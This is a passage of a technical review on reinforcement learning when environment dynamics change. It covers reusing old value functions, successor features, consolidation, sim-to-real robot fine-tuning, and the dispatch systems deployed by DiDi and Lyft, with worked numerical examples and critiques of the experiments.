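At the bridge with p = 0.2, the average error for Bridge is 8.28 − 9 = −0.72. A network that fits this error exactly lowers Bridge to 8.28, which is still above Road. Since the target contains only old values, a perfect correction has the same effect as one sweep of value iteration. A second network would lower Bridge to 7.76, and the agent would then take the road. In their experiments, Lee and Lee add one network per change and shrink its contribution with a factor of 0.1. If that factor multiplies the correction, Bridge falls only to 8.93.

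The proof that each new network reduces the squared error keeps the targets fixed at their old values. The targets depend on the values too, so the real Bellman error can rise. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, their errors are 1 and 0, and the new network can only raise both values by the same amount. The best fit raises both by 0.5, and the squared error against the fixed targets falls from 1 to 0.5. With γ = 0.9, however, raising the value of state 2 also raises the target for state 1 by 0.45. The real errors are now 0.95 and −0.5, and their squares add up to 1.15. The convergence theorem assumes that every new network lowers the real error, which this proof doesn't establish.

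The experiments changed gravity together with mass, force or friction in three simulated tasks. Acrobot is a two-link arm that has to swing upwards, and Hopper is a one-legged robot. The physics changed three times, at known times, and then went back to the original. The table gives average final returns and standard deviations over five runs.

| Environment | DQN | GB-DQN | DQN with recent data only | DQN with resets |
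| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | −154.8 ± 85.6 | −140.2 ± 88.5 | −149.6 ± 85.7 | −264.6 ± 130.8 |
| MountainCar | −176.3 ± 9.4 | −173.7 ± 17.5 | −182.2 ± 13.3 | −193.2 ± 7.5 |
| Hopper | 19.9 ± 40.0 | 20.2 ± 32.6 | 17.1 ± 38.7 | 16.3 ± 32.6 |

GB-DQN has the best average in every environment, but its lead over plain DQN is small compared with the variation between runs. In Hopper, the robot earns about one point for every step it stays upright, so a score of 20 in an episode that can last a thousand steps means no agent had learned to hop. GB-DQN also prioritized recent transitions in its replay buffer and plain DQN did not, which could explain part of any real difference. The evidence against resets is a little stronger in Acrobot and MountainCar, but five runs is a small sample.

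Lee and Lee argue that training takes about as much computation as training one DQN because only one network learns at a time, but they report no running times. The agent also has to store every earlier network and evaluate them all when it acts, and their number grows with each change. If engineers repair the bridge, Q_old is correct again, but GB-DQN still adds the earlier correction and needs another network to cancel it. An agent with a transient part would reset that part instead. Lee and Lee suggest removing or reweighting networks as future work.

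### Successor features

Successor features separate rewards from dynamics, as the successor representation does, but they count features, which are quantities the agent can observe in a state, instead of visits to each state. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of n features, r = φ(s′)·w. The successor features of an action are the expected discounted sum of the features that follow it,

ψ(s, a) = E [ φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + … ]

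and the action value is then Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w.

The bridge example can use two features, one for being at the goal and one for being at R. Each count includes an extra factor of γ because the agent still collects a state's reward one step after arriving. Bridge then has ψ = (0.9, 0) and Road has ψ = (0.81, 0.9). With weights of (10, 0), the Q-values are 9 and 8.1, as before. If someone now places a reward of 2 at R, the weights become (10, 2) and Road's Q-value rises to 8.1 + 1.8 = 9.9. The agent switches to the road at once, without relearning where either action leads. This works as long as the policy behind the stored features is still useful.

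After the bridge decays to p = 0.2, the correct features of Bridge are (0.76, 0.65), because most crossings fail and the agent then goes through R. With the stale features (0.9, 0) and the original weights, the agent still calculates a value of 9 for Bridge.

### Consolidation under gradual drift

*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* nevertheless applies them to changing dynamics, together with a mechanism that slows down the loss of old parameters. The mechanism, synaptic consolidation, comes from a model of memory in the brain. The agent keeps a chain of copies of its network's parameters, u₁ to u_K. Only u₁ learns from experience. After each learning step, every copy moves towards its neighbours:

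u_k ← u_k + (1/C_k) [ g_{k−1} (u_{k−1} − u_k) + g_k (u_{k+1} − u_k) ]

The equation for u₁ has only the second term. The chain is like a row of beakers connected by tubes, where C_k is the size of a beaker and g_k is the width of a tube. Further along the chain, the beakers get larger and the tubes narrower. If each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube is half as wide, each copy changes about a quarter as fast as the one before, and the last of nine copies changes about 65,000 times more slowly than the first. When the environment changes, the slow copies limit how quickly u₁ changes, and later they pull it back towards earlier parameters. Space-sampled value decay, by contrast, pulls values towards a fixed baseline that the agent never learned.

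One test changed both the dynamics and the rewards. In a set of four rooms that the agent sees through a camera, a random action replaced the chosen one with a probability that drifted between 0 and 0.45, and the rewards of two boxes swapped every 5 million frames. The other tests changed only the dynamics. Four simulated bodies (a half-cheetah, a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid) learned to walk or run over 2 million steps while their mass followed a noisy sine wave. The mass changed every ten episodes, which gives about 20 settings per run at the listed 10,000 steps per episode. The drift is therefore a series of small jumps with time to learn between them.

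The base agents were DQN in the rooms and TD3, an actor-critic method, for the bodies. The experiments compared two methods that protect old parameters with two that restore the ability to learn. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the protective methods, penalises changes to the parameters that matter most to the network's output. To restore the ability to learn, continual backprop reinitialises the hidden units that contribute least, and plasticity injection adds a new trainable last layer halfway through training.

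Over five runs per method, EWC and synaptic consolidation did better than plasticity injection in the rooms and both plasticity methods for the bodies. Synaptic consolidation did better than EWC. Continual backprop generally did not improve on plain TD3 and collapsed completely on the humanoid. Consolidating successor features worked better than consolidating Q-values. Larger versions of the TD3 baselines didn't close the gap, so the extra parameters don't explain it.

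The advantage of successor features depends on the size and pattern of the drift, however. In the rooms they were better at every level of slipping. For the bodies the results were mixed:

| Drift in body mass | Better target for consolidation |
| --- | --- |
| Sine wave, 25% of the maximum change | Q-values in general |
| Sine wave, 50% | Successor features for half-cheetah and humanoid, Q-values for walker and quadruped |
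| Sine wave, 100% | Successor features for all four |
| Irregular, non-periodic wave | Successor features for half-cheetah and walker, Q-values for quadruped and humanoid |
| Random drift around an average | About equal |

The study suggests that successor features perform worse when the mass is harder to predict. It is also uncertain to what extent they predict features in these tests, because the training loss compares only the product ψ·w with an ordinary Q-learning target, and many different ψ would fit equally well. For three of the four bodies, the learning rate for w was 10⁻⁸ or lower. With one update every ten steps, a weight could change by only about 0.002 over the whole run. The agent therefore learned Q-values as a combination of ten outputs with almost constant weights, and the gain may come from this network structure rather than from separating rewards and dynamics.

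Synaptic consolidation also slows training, because the copies have to update one after another. Each added copy slows it further, and the full method was the slowest tested, but six or more copies learned better than three. The chain of copies doesn't work with Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, because Adam rescales small updates, which removes the difference in speed between the copies.

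### Why results on forgetting differ

These experiments differ from those in which agents did better after forgetting, both in whether old conditions came back and in what the agent forgot, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other.

| Study | Change | Old conditions return | What the agent forgets | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | Motors at half strength | No | Old transitions | Better |
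| Yang and colleagues | Motors alternate between half and full strength | Yes | Old transitions | Worse |
| Störck and colleagues | Force, engine power or mass falls | No | Values, gradually | Better |
| Ahn and colleagues | New robot task | No | Both networks | Better |
| Anand and Precup | Goal rewards swap | Yes | Whole table or network | Slow relearning |
| *Balancing Plasticity and Stability* | Body mass drifts up and down | Yes | Little-used units | Generally no better |

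Forgetting helped when the change was permanent, but usually didn't when old conditions returned. The clearest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' walker task, where forgetting had opposite effects depending on whether the same loss of strength was permanent or temporary. An exception is Störck and colleagues' lander task, where forgetting helped even though old conditions returned. In that task, only the reward switched back and forth.

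The speed of drift also matters. Suppose a correct value rises and falls as a sine wave of height A. An agent that always uses the long-run average has a mean squared error of A²/2. An agent whose values lag by an angle θ of the cycle has a mean squared error of A²(1 − cos θ), which is lower only when the lag is less than a sixth of a cycle or more than five sixths. At a lag of half a cycle, its error is four times that of the average. The latest values are therefore hard to improve on when drift is slow, while an average such as the permanent part is safer when drift is fast compared with learning. If the value keeps falling and never returns, the long-run average gets steadily worse and the agent should rely on recent experience.

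The choice of baselines further limits the conclusion about gradual drift. In the appendix of *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, plasticity injection freezes the old last layer and adds two identical new ones, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. The new layers cancel at first, so adding them doesn't change the agent's values. Training then updates only one of them, so the agent in effect learns a correction to its old values. Continual backprop also leaves most of the network in place. Neither method discards the old values, so the experiments show that protecting parameters helps under recurring drift, but they don't compare this with a full restart. They do include PPO, which trains only on fresh data. It did worse than consolidated successor features for these bodies despite using more samples, although it had done well under two of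 the three one-way changes that Störck and colleagues tested.

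## Evidence from robots and running services

A robot trained in a simulator faces one large, permanent change in dynamics when it starts work in the real world. Real objects slide, bend and stick differently from simulated ones, so the values the robot has learned may no longer be accurate. In the experiments above, forgetting mostly helped after permanent changes, but those agents ran in simulation, where new experience is easier to collect than on a physical robot.

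### Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning

Yin and colleagues developed Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning (SGFT) for this situation. The robot keeps the simulator's state values, V_sim, exactly as they are and relearns how to get from one state to another. It starts with the policy from the simulator and repeats this loop:

- It attempts the task in the real world and records every transition.
- It replaces the reward for each step by r + γV_sim(s′) − V_sim(s), which favours steps to states with a higher simulated value.
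- It fits a model of the real dynamics to the recorded transitions.
- It improves its policy on the recorded data and on short sequences generated by the model, counting only the next H steps of shaped reward.

This is equivalent to H-step lookahead with V_sim as the final value.

Suppose the robot has to push a towel across a table, each step has a reward of −0.5, and γ is 0.99. The current state has a simulated value of −4. A push that moves the towel to a state worth −3 scores −0.5 + 0.99 × (−3) + 4 = 0.53. A push that slides over the towel without moving it scores −0.5 + 0.99 × (−4) + 4 = −0.46. The robot learns from a single step which push is better, without waiting for the attempt to end.

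Yin and colleagues built two versions. One uses SAC with H = 1, so its critic only has to predict the next shaped reward. The other uses TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, and looks four steps ahead. In the SAC version, they reset the Q-value critic to random weights before real-world training but froze the state-value network. Discarding the old Q-values and keeping the old V also worked in the corridor with swapped buttons. The robot also keeps the simulator's policy and dynamics model as starting points.

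The five tasks used a Franka robot arm that received five commands per second:

- hammering a nail with high and variable friction into a board
- inserting a table leg into its hole
- pushing a puck to the edge of a table without letting it fall
- pushing a towel
- pushing a soft toy ball

The simulator modelled the towel and the ball as pucks, so its errors went beyond wrong parameter values. Policies taken straight from the simulator did poorly on all five tasks. Neither training them on randomised physics nor fitting the simulator's parameters to real data solved the problem.

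With SGFT, the robot reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70% at insertion within two hours. Each hammering attempt lasts 50 steps, or ten seconds, so the robot could make at most 360 attempts in an hour. SGFT learned faster and ended with higher success rates than both RLPD, which trained a new policy, and ordinary fine-tuning with SAC, TD-MPC2 or IQL.

The comparison with TD-MPC2 is the most informative about reusing an old value function. Both agents plan with a learned model and a critic from the simulator, and the agent that freezes the critic performed better than the one that keeps training it.

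### Why ordinary fine-tuning got worse first

Agents that continued training from the simulator's networks had periods when their success rate fell sharply. Yin and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network has learned. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the simulator only to set the initial weights, so nothing in the training objective preserves the motions that worked there. The critic must also estimate returns over the whole task from a few real attempts, and its early errors can pull the policy away from behaviour that was nearly right. SGFT keeps V_sim in the reward, so moving the hammer towards the nail continues to earn a bonus.

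A baseline that used the same shaped reward over the full horizon also did worse than SGFT. Yin and colleagues conclude that the robot needs both the shaped reward and short model rollouts. But the baseline differed from SGFT in both its horizon and its use of a model, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

The experiments varied the horizon H only in transfers between two simulators, one of which stood in for reality. The horizon hardly mattered for a simulated walker, but a longer one helped a great deal when the task was to put a peg on a rope into a hole. Looking further ahead makes the agent rely less on V_sim, which is useful when success depends on precise movements that the first simulator got slightly wrong. The real insertion task was also the hardest of the five, which fits this explanation, but the robot experiments can't confirm it because each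 algorithm ran with only one horizon.

The tasks also suited the method. In hammering, for example, the reward is −10 times the nail's remaining distance from its goal, however hard the robot swings, so a motion keeps its simulated value even if it now takes more force. The robot also has to measure object positions to calculate its rewards, and Yin and colleagues say that learning directly from camera images is still an unsolved problem. They found that every method took a long time to tune for the real world.

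### When frozen values become a limit

*Simulation Distillation* (2026) similarly freezes the robot's reward and value models and updates its dynamics model with real data. On two precise manipulation tasks and two tasks for four-legged robots, this method improved performance faster and more reliably than earlier fine-tuning methods, which often collapsed or made little progress. But the frozen values can limit performance. If V_sim is almost the same for a leg at the edge of its hole and one that has gone in, the robot has little incentive to finish inserting it. The study suggests that near-perfect success may require updating some of the values as well.

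*SLowRL* (2026) found a stronger reason to update learned value functions, or critics. It adapts walking and jumping policies with a low-rank correction, which changes the network's weights along only a few directions. A very small correction was enough for the policy, so most of the skill learned in the simulator was still usable. But adapting the policy without also adapting the critic left a significant error. The study concludes that a critic tied to the simulator's dynamics incorrectly estimates which actions are better than average and destabilises learning.

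These results conflict with the case for freezing the value function. The type of robot doesn't explain the difference, since *Simulation Distillation* also worked on four-legged robots. More likely, the ranking of states by value stays the same in some tasks but changes in others. For example, a puck nearer the edge is better under almost any friction, but a crouching robot's chance of making a good jump depends on how its real motors respond.

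### Transferring exploration instead of the solution

Another approach uses the simulator to learn how to explore. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, argue that exploring requires less precision than solving the task. A robot that can't push a puck to the right place may still be able to touch it in many ways, and the resulting data shows how the real puck moves.

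In their theory, the simulator's error ε_sim is half the transition change η between simulator and reality. For a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy that is best in the simulator loses at most 2H²ε_sim in reality. At H = 40, the loss can never exceed 40, so this guarantee is useful only if ε_sim is below 1/80. To do better, the agent has to learn from real experience, and collecting it by adding random actions to the simulator's policy can be very slow.

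One example is a combination lock with two actions. The agent reaches a particular state near the end only if it has chosen the first action every time. In the simulator that state is a poor one, so the best policy there chooses the second action and never reaches it. In reality the state leads to the highest reward. With a horizon of H = 20, purely random choices reach it about once in 524,000 episodes. This is a harder version of the repaired bridge. But the simulator correctly models how to reach the state, so a policy trained there to visit every state can find it quickly.

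The proposed algorithm trains a set of such exploration policies in the simulator. In the real environment, the agent follows one of them up to some step h, acts at random for the rest of the episode, and repeats this for every h. It then learns a policy from all the data, tests it against the simulator's best policy, and keeps the better one.

The random part is necessary because a policy that covers every state in the simulator may still miss important states in reality. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the exploration policies get within a logarithmic number of steps of the states that matter. Random actions can cover that distance because, with two actions, there are 2ᵏ sequences of k steps, which is only H sequences when k = log₂ H.

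The main condition is

ε_sim ≤ λ / (64dHA³)

where d is the number of features that describe the dynamics, A is the number of actions, and λ measures how well policies in the simulator can reach every part of the feature space. If it holds, the agent can get as close to the best real policy as it likes, and the number of real episodes grows polynomially with H instead of exponentially.

The guarantee is far from practical, however. For the combination lock, it requires ε_sim ≤ 1/(8192H), or about three in a million at H = 40. The bound on the number of episodes grows with H¹⁶ and with the inverse eighth power of the permitted loss, so halving that loss multiplies the bound by 256.

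The experiments used a simpler version that trains several policies at once and rewards each for solving the task and for behaving differently from the others. SAC then learns from the data they collect. In the real-world test, 15 exploration policies helped a Franka arm learn to push a puck to the edge of a surface. The robot succeeded in all six runs, while ordinary fine-tuning of the simulator's policy failed in all six. Similar differences appeared between pairs of simulators. When a robot had to touch a hanging ball and received a reward only on contact, the simulator's policy never touched it, so SAC had no rewards to learn from. The exploration policies touched it occasionally, which gave SAC enough rewards to learn the task.

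This is evidence for reusing a simulator but not its values, because the robot experiment transfers policies. The two approaches also have different weaknesses. In the combination lock, SGFT with a short horizon would follow V_sim to the second action and get the reward the simulator predicted, but it would miss the better route because V_sim ranks it lower. Exploration policies can find that route, but they use real attempts on behaviour that V_sim could have ruled out. No experiment has compared the two directly, although both have been tested on puck pushing with a Franka arm.

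### Ride-hailing values at DiDi

Ride-hailing companies face continuing change, much of it recurrent. Every few seconds, a dispatch system matches waiting passengers with available drivers. A trip also moves the driver, so a good match takes into account what the driver can earn at the destination. The usual score for a match is

fare + γᵗ V(destination) − V(current position)

where t is the length of the trip and V is the income a driver can expect from a place onwards. The system then chooses the set of matches with the highest total score.

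For example, ignoring discounting, suppose a driver is in a district worth $30. One trip pays $12 and ends in a district worth $20, so it scores 12 + 20 − 30 = 2. Another pays $9 and ends in a different district worth $30, so it scores 9 + 30 − 30 = 9 and the system chooses it. If demand at the second trip's destination has just collapsed and that district is now worth $15, the correct score is 9 + 15 − 30 = −6, but a system with stale values still sends the driver there.

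*Ride-Hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* describes how the Chinese company DiDi moved its dispatching from pure optimisation to learned values. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, an early version of the system stored these values in a table and ran in more than twenty cities. A later version used a neural network trained on past trips.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Value Function is All You Need*, combined such old values with new ones. Their method, V1D3, learns one value function offline, usually from about a month of trips, with the time of day as an input. A second one starts from random weights each day and learns from every round of dispatching. At five points in the day when the pattern of orders typically shifts, the system blends the two:

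V ← 0.2 V_online + 0.8 V_offline

At these points, the offline values may be less outdated than the online values, even though they are older. At the end of the morning rush, the online values still describe the rush, while the offline values describe a typical midday. If a district's online value is 50 and its offline value for midday is 30, the blend starts at 34. Online learning then adjusts it for whatever is unusual that day. In one simulated test, 300 extra requests arrived in the same place within four minutes. The values there rose until the requests stopped, then returned to normal.

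Tang and colleagues tested dispatching in DiDi's simulator, which replays real requests and drivers' working hours. The table, calculated from their results, shows the gain in total driver income over a system that only minimises pickup distances. Each figure covers two days.

| City and days | Online values only | Offline values only | Blend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, weekdays | 4.7% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
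| A, weekend | 3.6% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| B, weekdays | 5.1% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| B, weekend | 2.4% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| C, weekdays | 3.9% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| C, weekend | 5.3% | 2.2% | 8.0% |

Most of the income gain came without the offline values, but adding them raised income by 0.5% to 2.6% in every case. Used alone, the offline values produced the highest share of accepted requests in five of the six cases. Tang and colleagues suspect that the larger offline dataset gives smoother values, which spread drivers more evenly over the city.

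Acting on learned values can also make them wrong. In a test of sending idle drivers to new areas, a prize-winning method trained offline worked well with 100 vehicles, but its income per vehicle fell by over 15% with 2,000 vehicles, more than a fifth of the fleet. V1D3's income per vehicle fell by less than 0.7%. Its online updates helped, as did choosing destinations partly at random so that vehicles didn't all go to the same place.

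### What DiDi deployed

DiDi's deployed system dropped the offline values. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022) give practical reasons: offline training needs large and varied datasets, querying a neural network for every possible match is slow, and a good blending scheme is hard to set up. Their system stores one value per location, starts them all at zero and updates them every ten seconds.

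Because the values start from zero, they contain little information in the morning, so the system gives fares more weight early in the day and the values more weight later. Tuning in the simulator gave the values a weight of 0.57 at the start of the day and 0.99 at the end in one city, and 0.24 and 0.81 in another. In the second city, where passengers cancelled often, a system with only offline values raised driver income slightly more than the new one did (1.5% against 1.4%). Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues think that online values lead to many cancelled trips in the early hours, before enough data has come in.

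They then tested a limited version for two weeks in five cities, alternating every three hours between it and a conventional system that ignored future income.

| City | Observations (millions) | Driver income | Completed requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 4.46 | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II | 6.08 | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV | 1.04 | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | 0.47 | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI | 0.19 | +0.15% | −1.10% |

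Driver income rose by 1.34%, weighted by volume. In the smallest cities it rose little or fell, possibly because drivers and requests are so sparse there that the nearest match is usually a good one. A system that learns only from today's trips also has less data in a small city, so old values might have helped most there, but the test didn't include them.

DiDi made the system its main dispatcher in one large city outside China in late December 2021. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues compared that city's performance with a forecast based on its own history and on 36 nearby cities, and estimated a 5.3% improvement. This is weaker evidence than the switching test because the deployment was recent, the measure was an undisclosed mixture of metrics, and the researchers acknowledge that seasonal changes may have contributed.

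### Lyft's continuous updates

The American company Lyft began work on a similar system in early 2020, as the pandemic changed travel patterns. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* that earlier systems learned values from historical data and then left them unchanged for perhaps a week. Lyft's system updates its values after every round of matching. When a driver gets a trip, the system uses the fare and the value of the destination to adjust the value of the starting point. While a driver stays idle, the value of that place falls slightly every four seconds, so areas with too many drivers lose value without the system having to detect the change separately.

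Lyft calculates each value as a weighted sum over features such as map zones, time periods and vehicle types, so that one trip also updates the values of similar situations. Otherwise, the values for places with few trips would rarely be updated. Azagirre and colleagues avoided a neural network because they considered it too opaque for such a critical service.

In Miami, the learned values changed around New Year's Eve, when demand rose and drivers were scarce. They started the week close to the previous week's values, rose above them on New Year's Eve and came back down over the last two days. Starting from old values suits a temporary disturbance like this because the system can return to normal without a restart.

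Lyft tested the system in 2021 by switching it on and off for a month across all its regions. It couldn't simply assign half the passengers to each version, because both halves would share the same drivers. Azagirre and colleagues report these changes:

- The share of requests with no available driver fell by 13%.
- Passenger cancellations fell by 3%.
- The share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%.
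- Annual revenue rose by more than $30 million, according to Lyft's internal estimate.

Lyft introduced the system everywhere later that year.

Judging by Lyft's test, DiDi's figure of 1.34% is probably too low. Most measures in Lyft's test took two to three hours to settle after each switch, because the system can only move drivers by giving them trips. Lyft therefore needed periods of more than four hours, whereas DiDi's three-hour periods would have ended just as the full effect appeared. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues also say that this kind of test usually underestimates long-term effects.

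### Separating old values from the rest of the system

Neither company's field test isolates the contribution of old values, because both compared a complete learning system with one that ignored future income. DiDi's new system also smoothed fares and accounted for cancellations, and any of its parts may have produced some of the gain. The only direct comparison of old, new and blended values comes from DiDi's simulator.

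Later tests show that a company can isolate the effect of one component of a dispatch system. *EXHOLD* (2026) describes a DiDi system that decides whether to delay a match in case a better one appears. DiDi tested it for 21 days in five Brazilian cities, alternating every 30 minutes with an older system of prediction models and hand-written rules. Its successor, *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026), ran against *EXHOLD* for 28 days in May and June 2026. The two systems had the same policy architecture, simulator and safety limits, and differed only in how the policy learned. The same design could compare two dispatchers that differ only in whether they begin the day with last month's values or with zeros.

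*GenMatch* (2026) trains a model to produce matches directly, without explicit scores. In a live test, the model raised the total value of rides by 1.48% over a version that kept a separate scoring step. But the "value function" it replaces is a hand-written formula for combining predictions about a possible match, so this result is weak evidence about learned long-term values.

The field data also can't separate changed dynamics from changed demand. In Lyft's model of a single driver, an assigned trip always takes the driver to its destination. A surge in requests changes only how soon the next trip comes, what it pays and where it leads, while a traffic jam changes how long the trip takes. If the whole city is modeled as a single MDP, the arrival of requests is part of the transition function, so a surge in demand is a change in dynamics. In either model, V combines all these effects in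 one number. The rise in Miami's values shows that drivers could expect to earn more, but not how much of the increase came from extra passengers rather than missing drivers.
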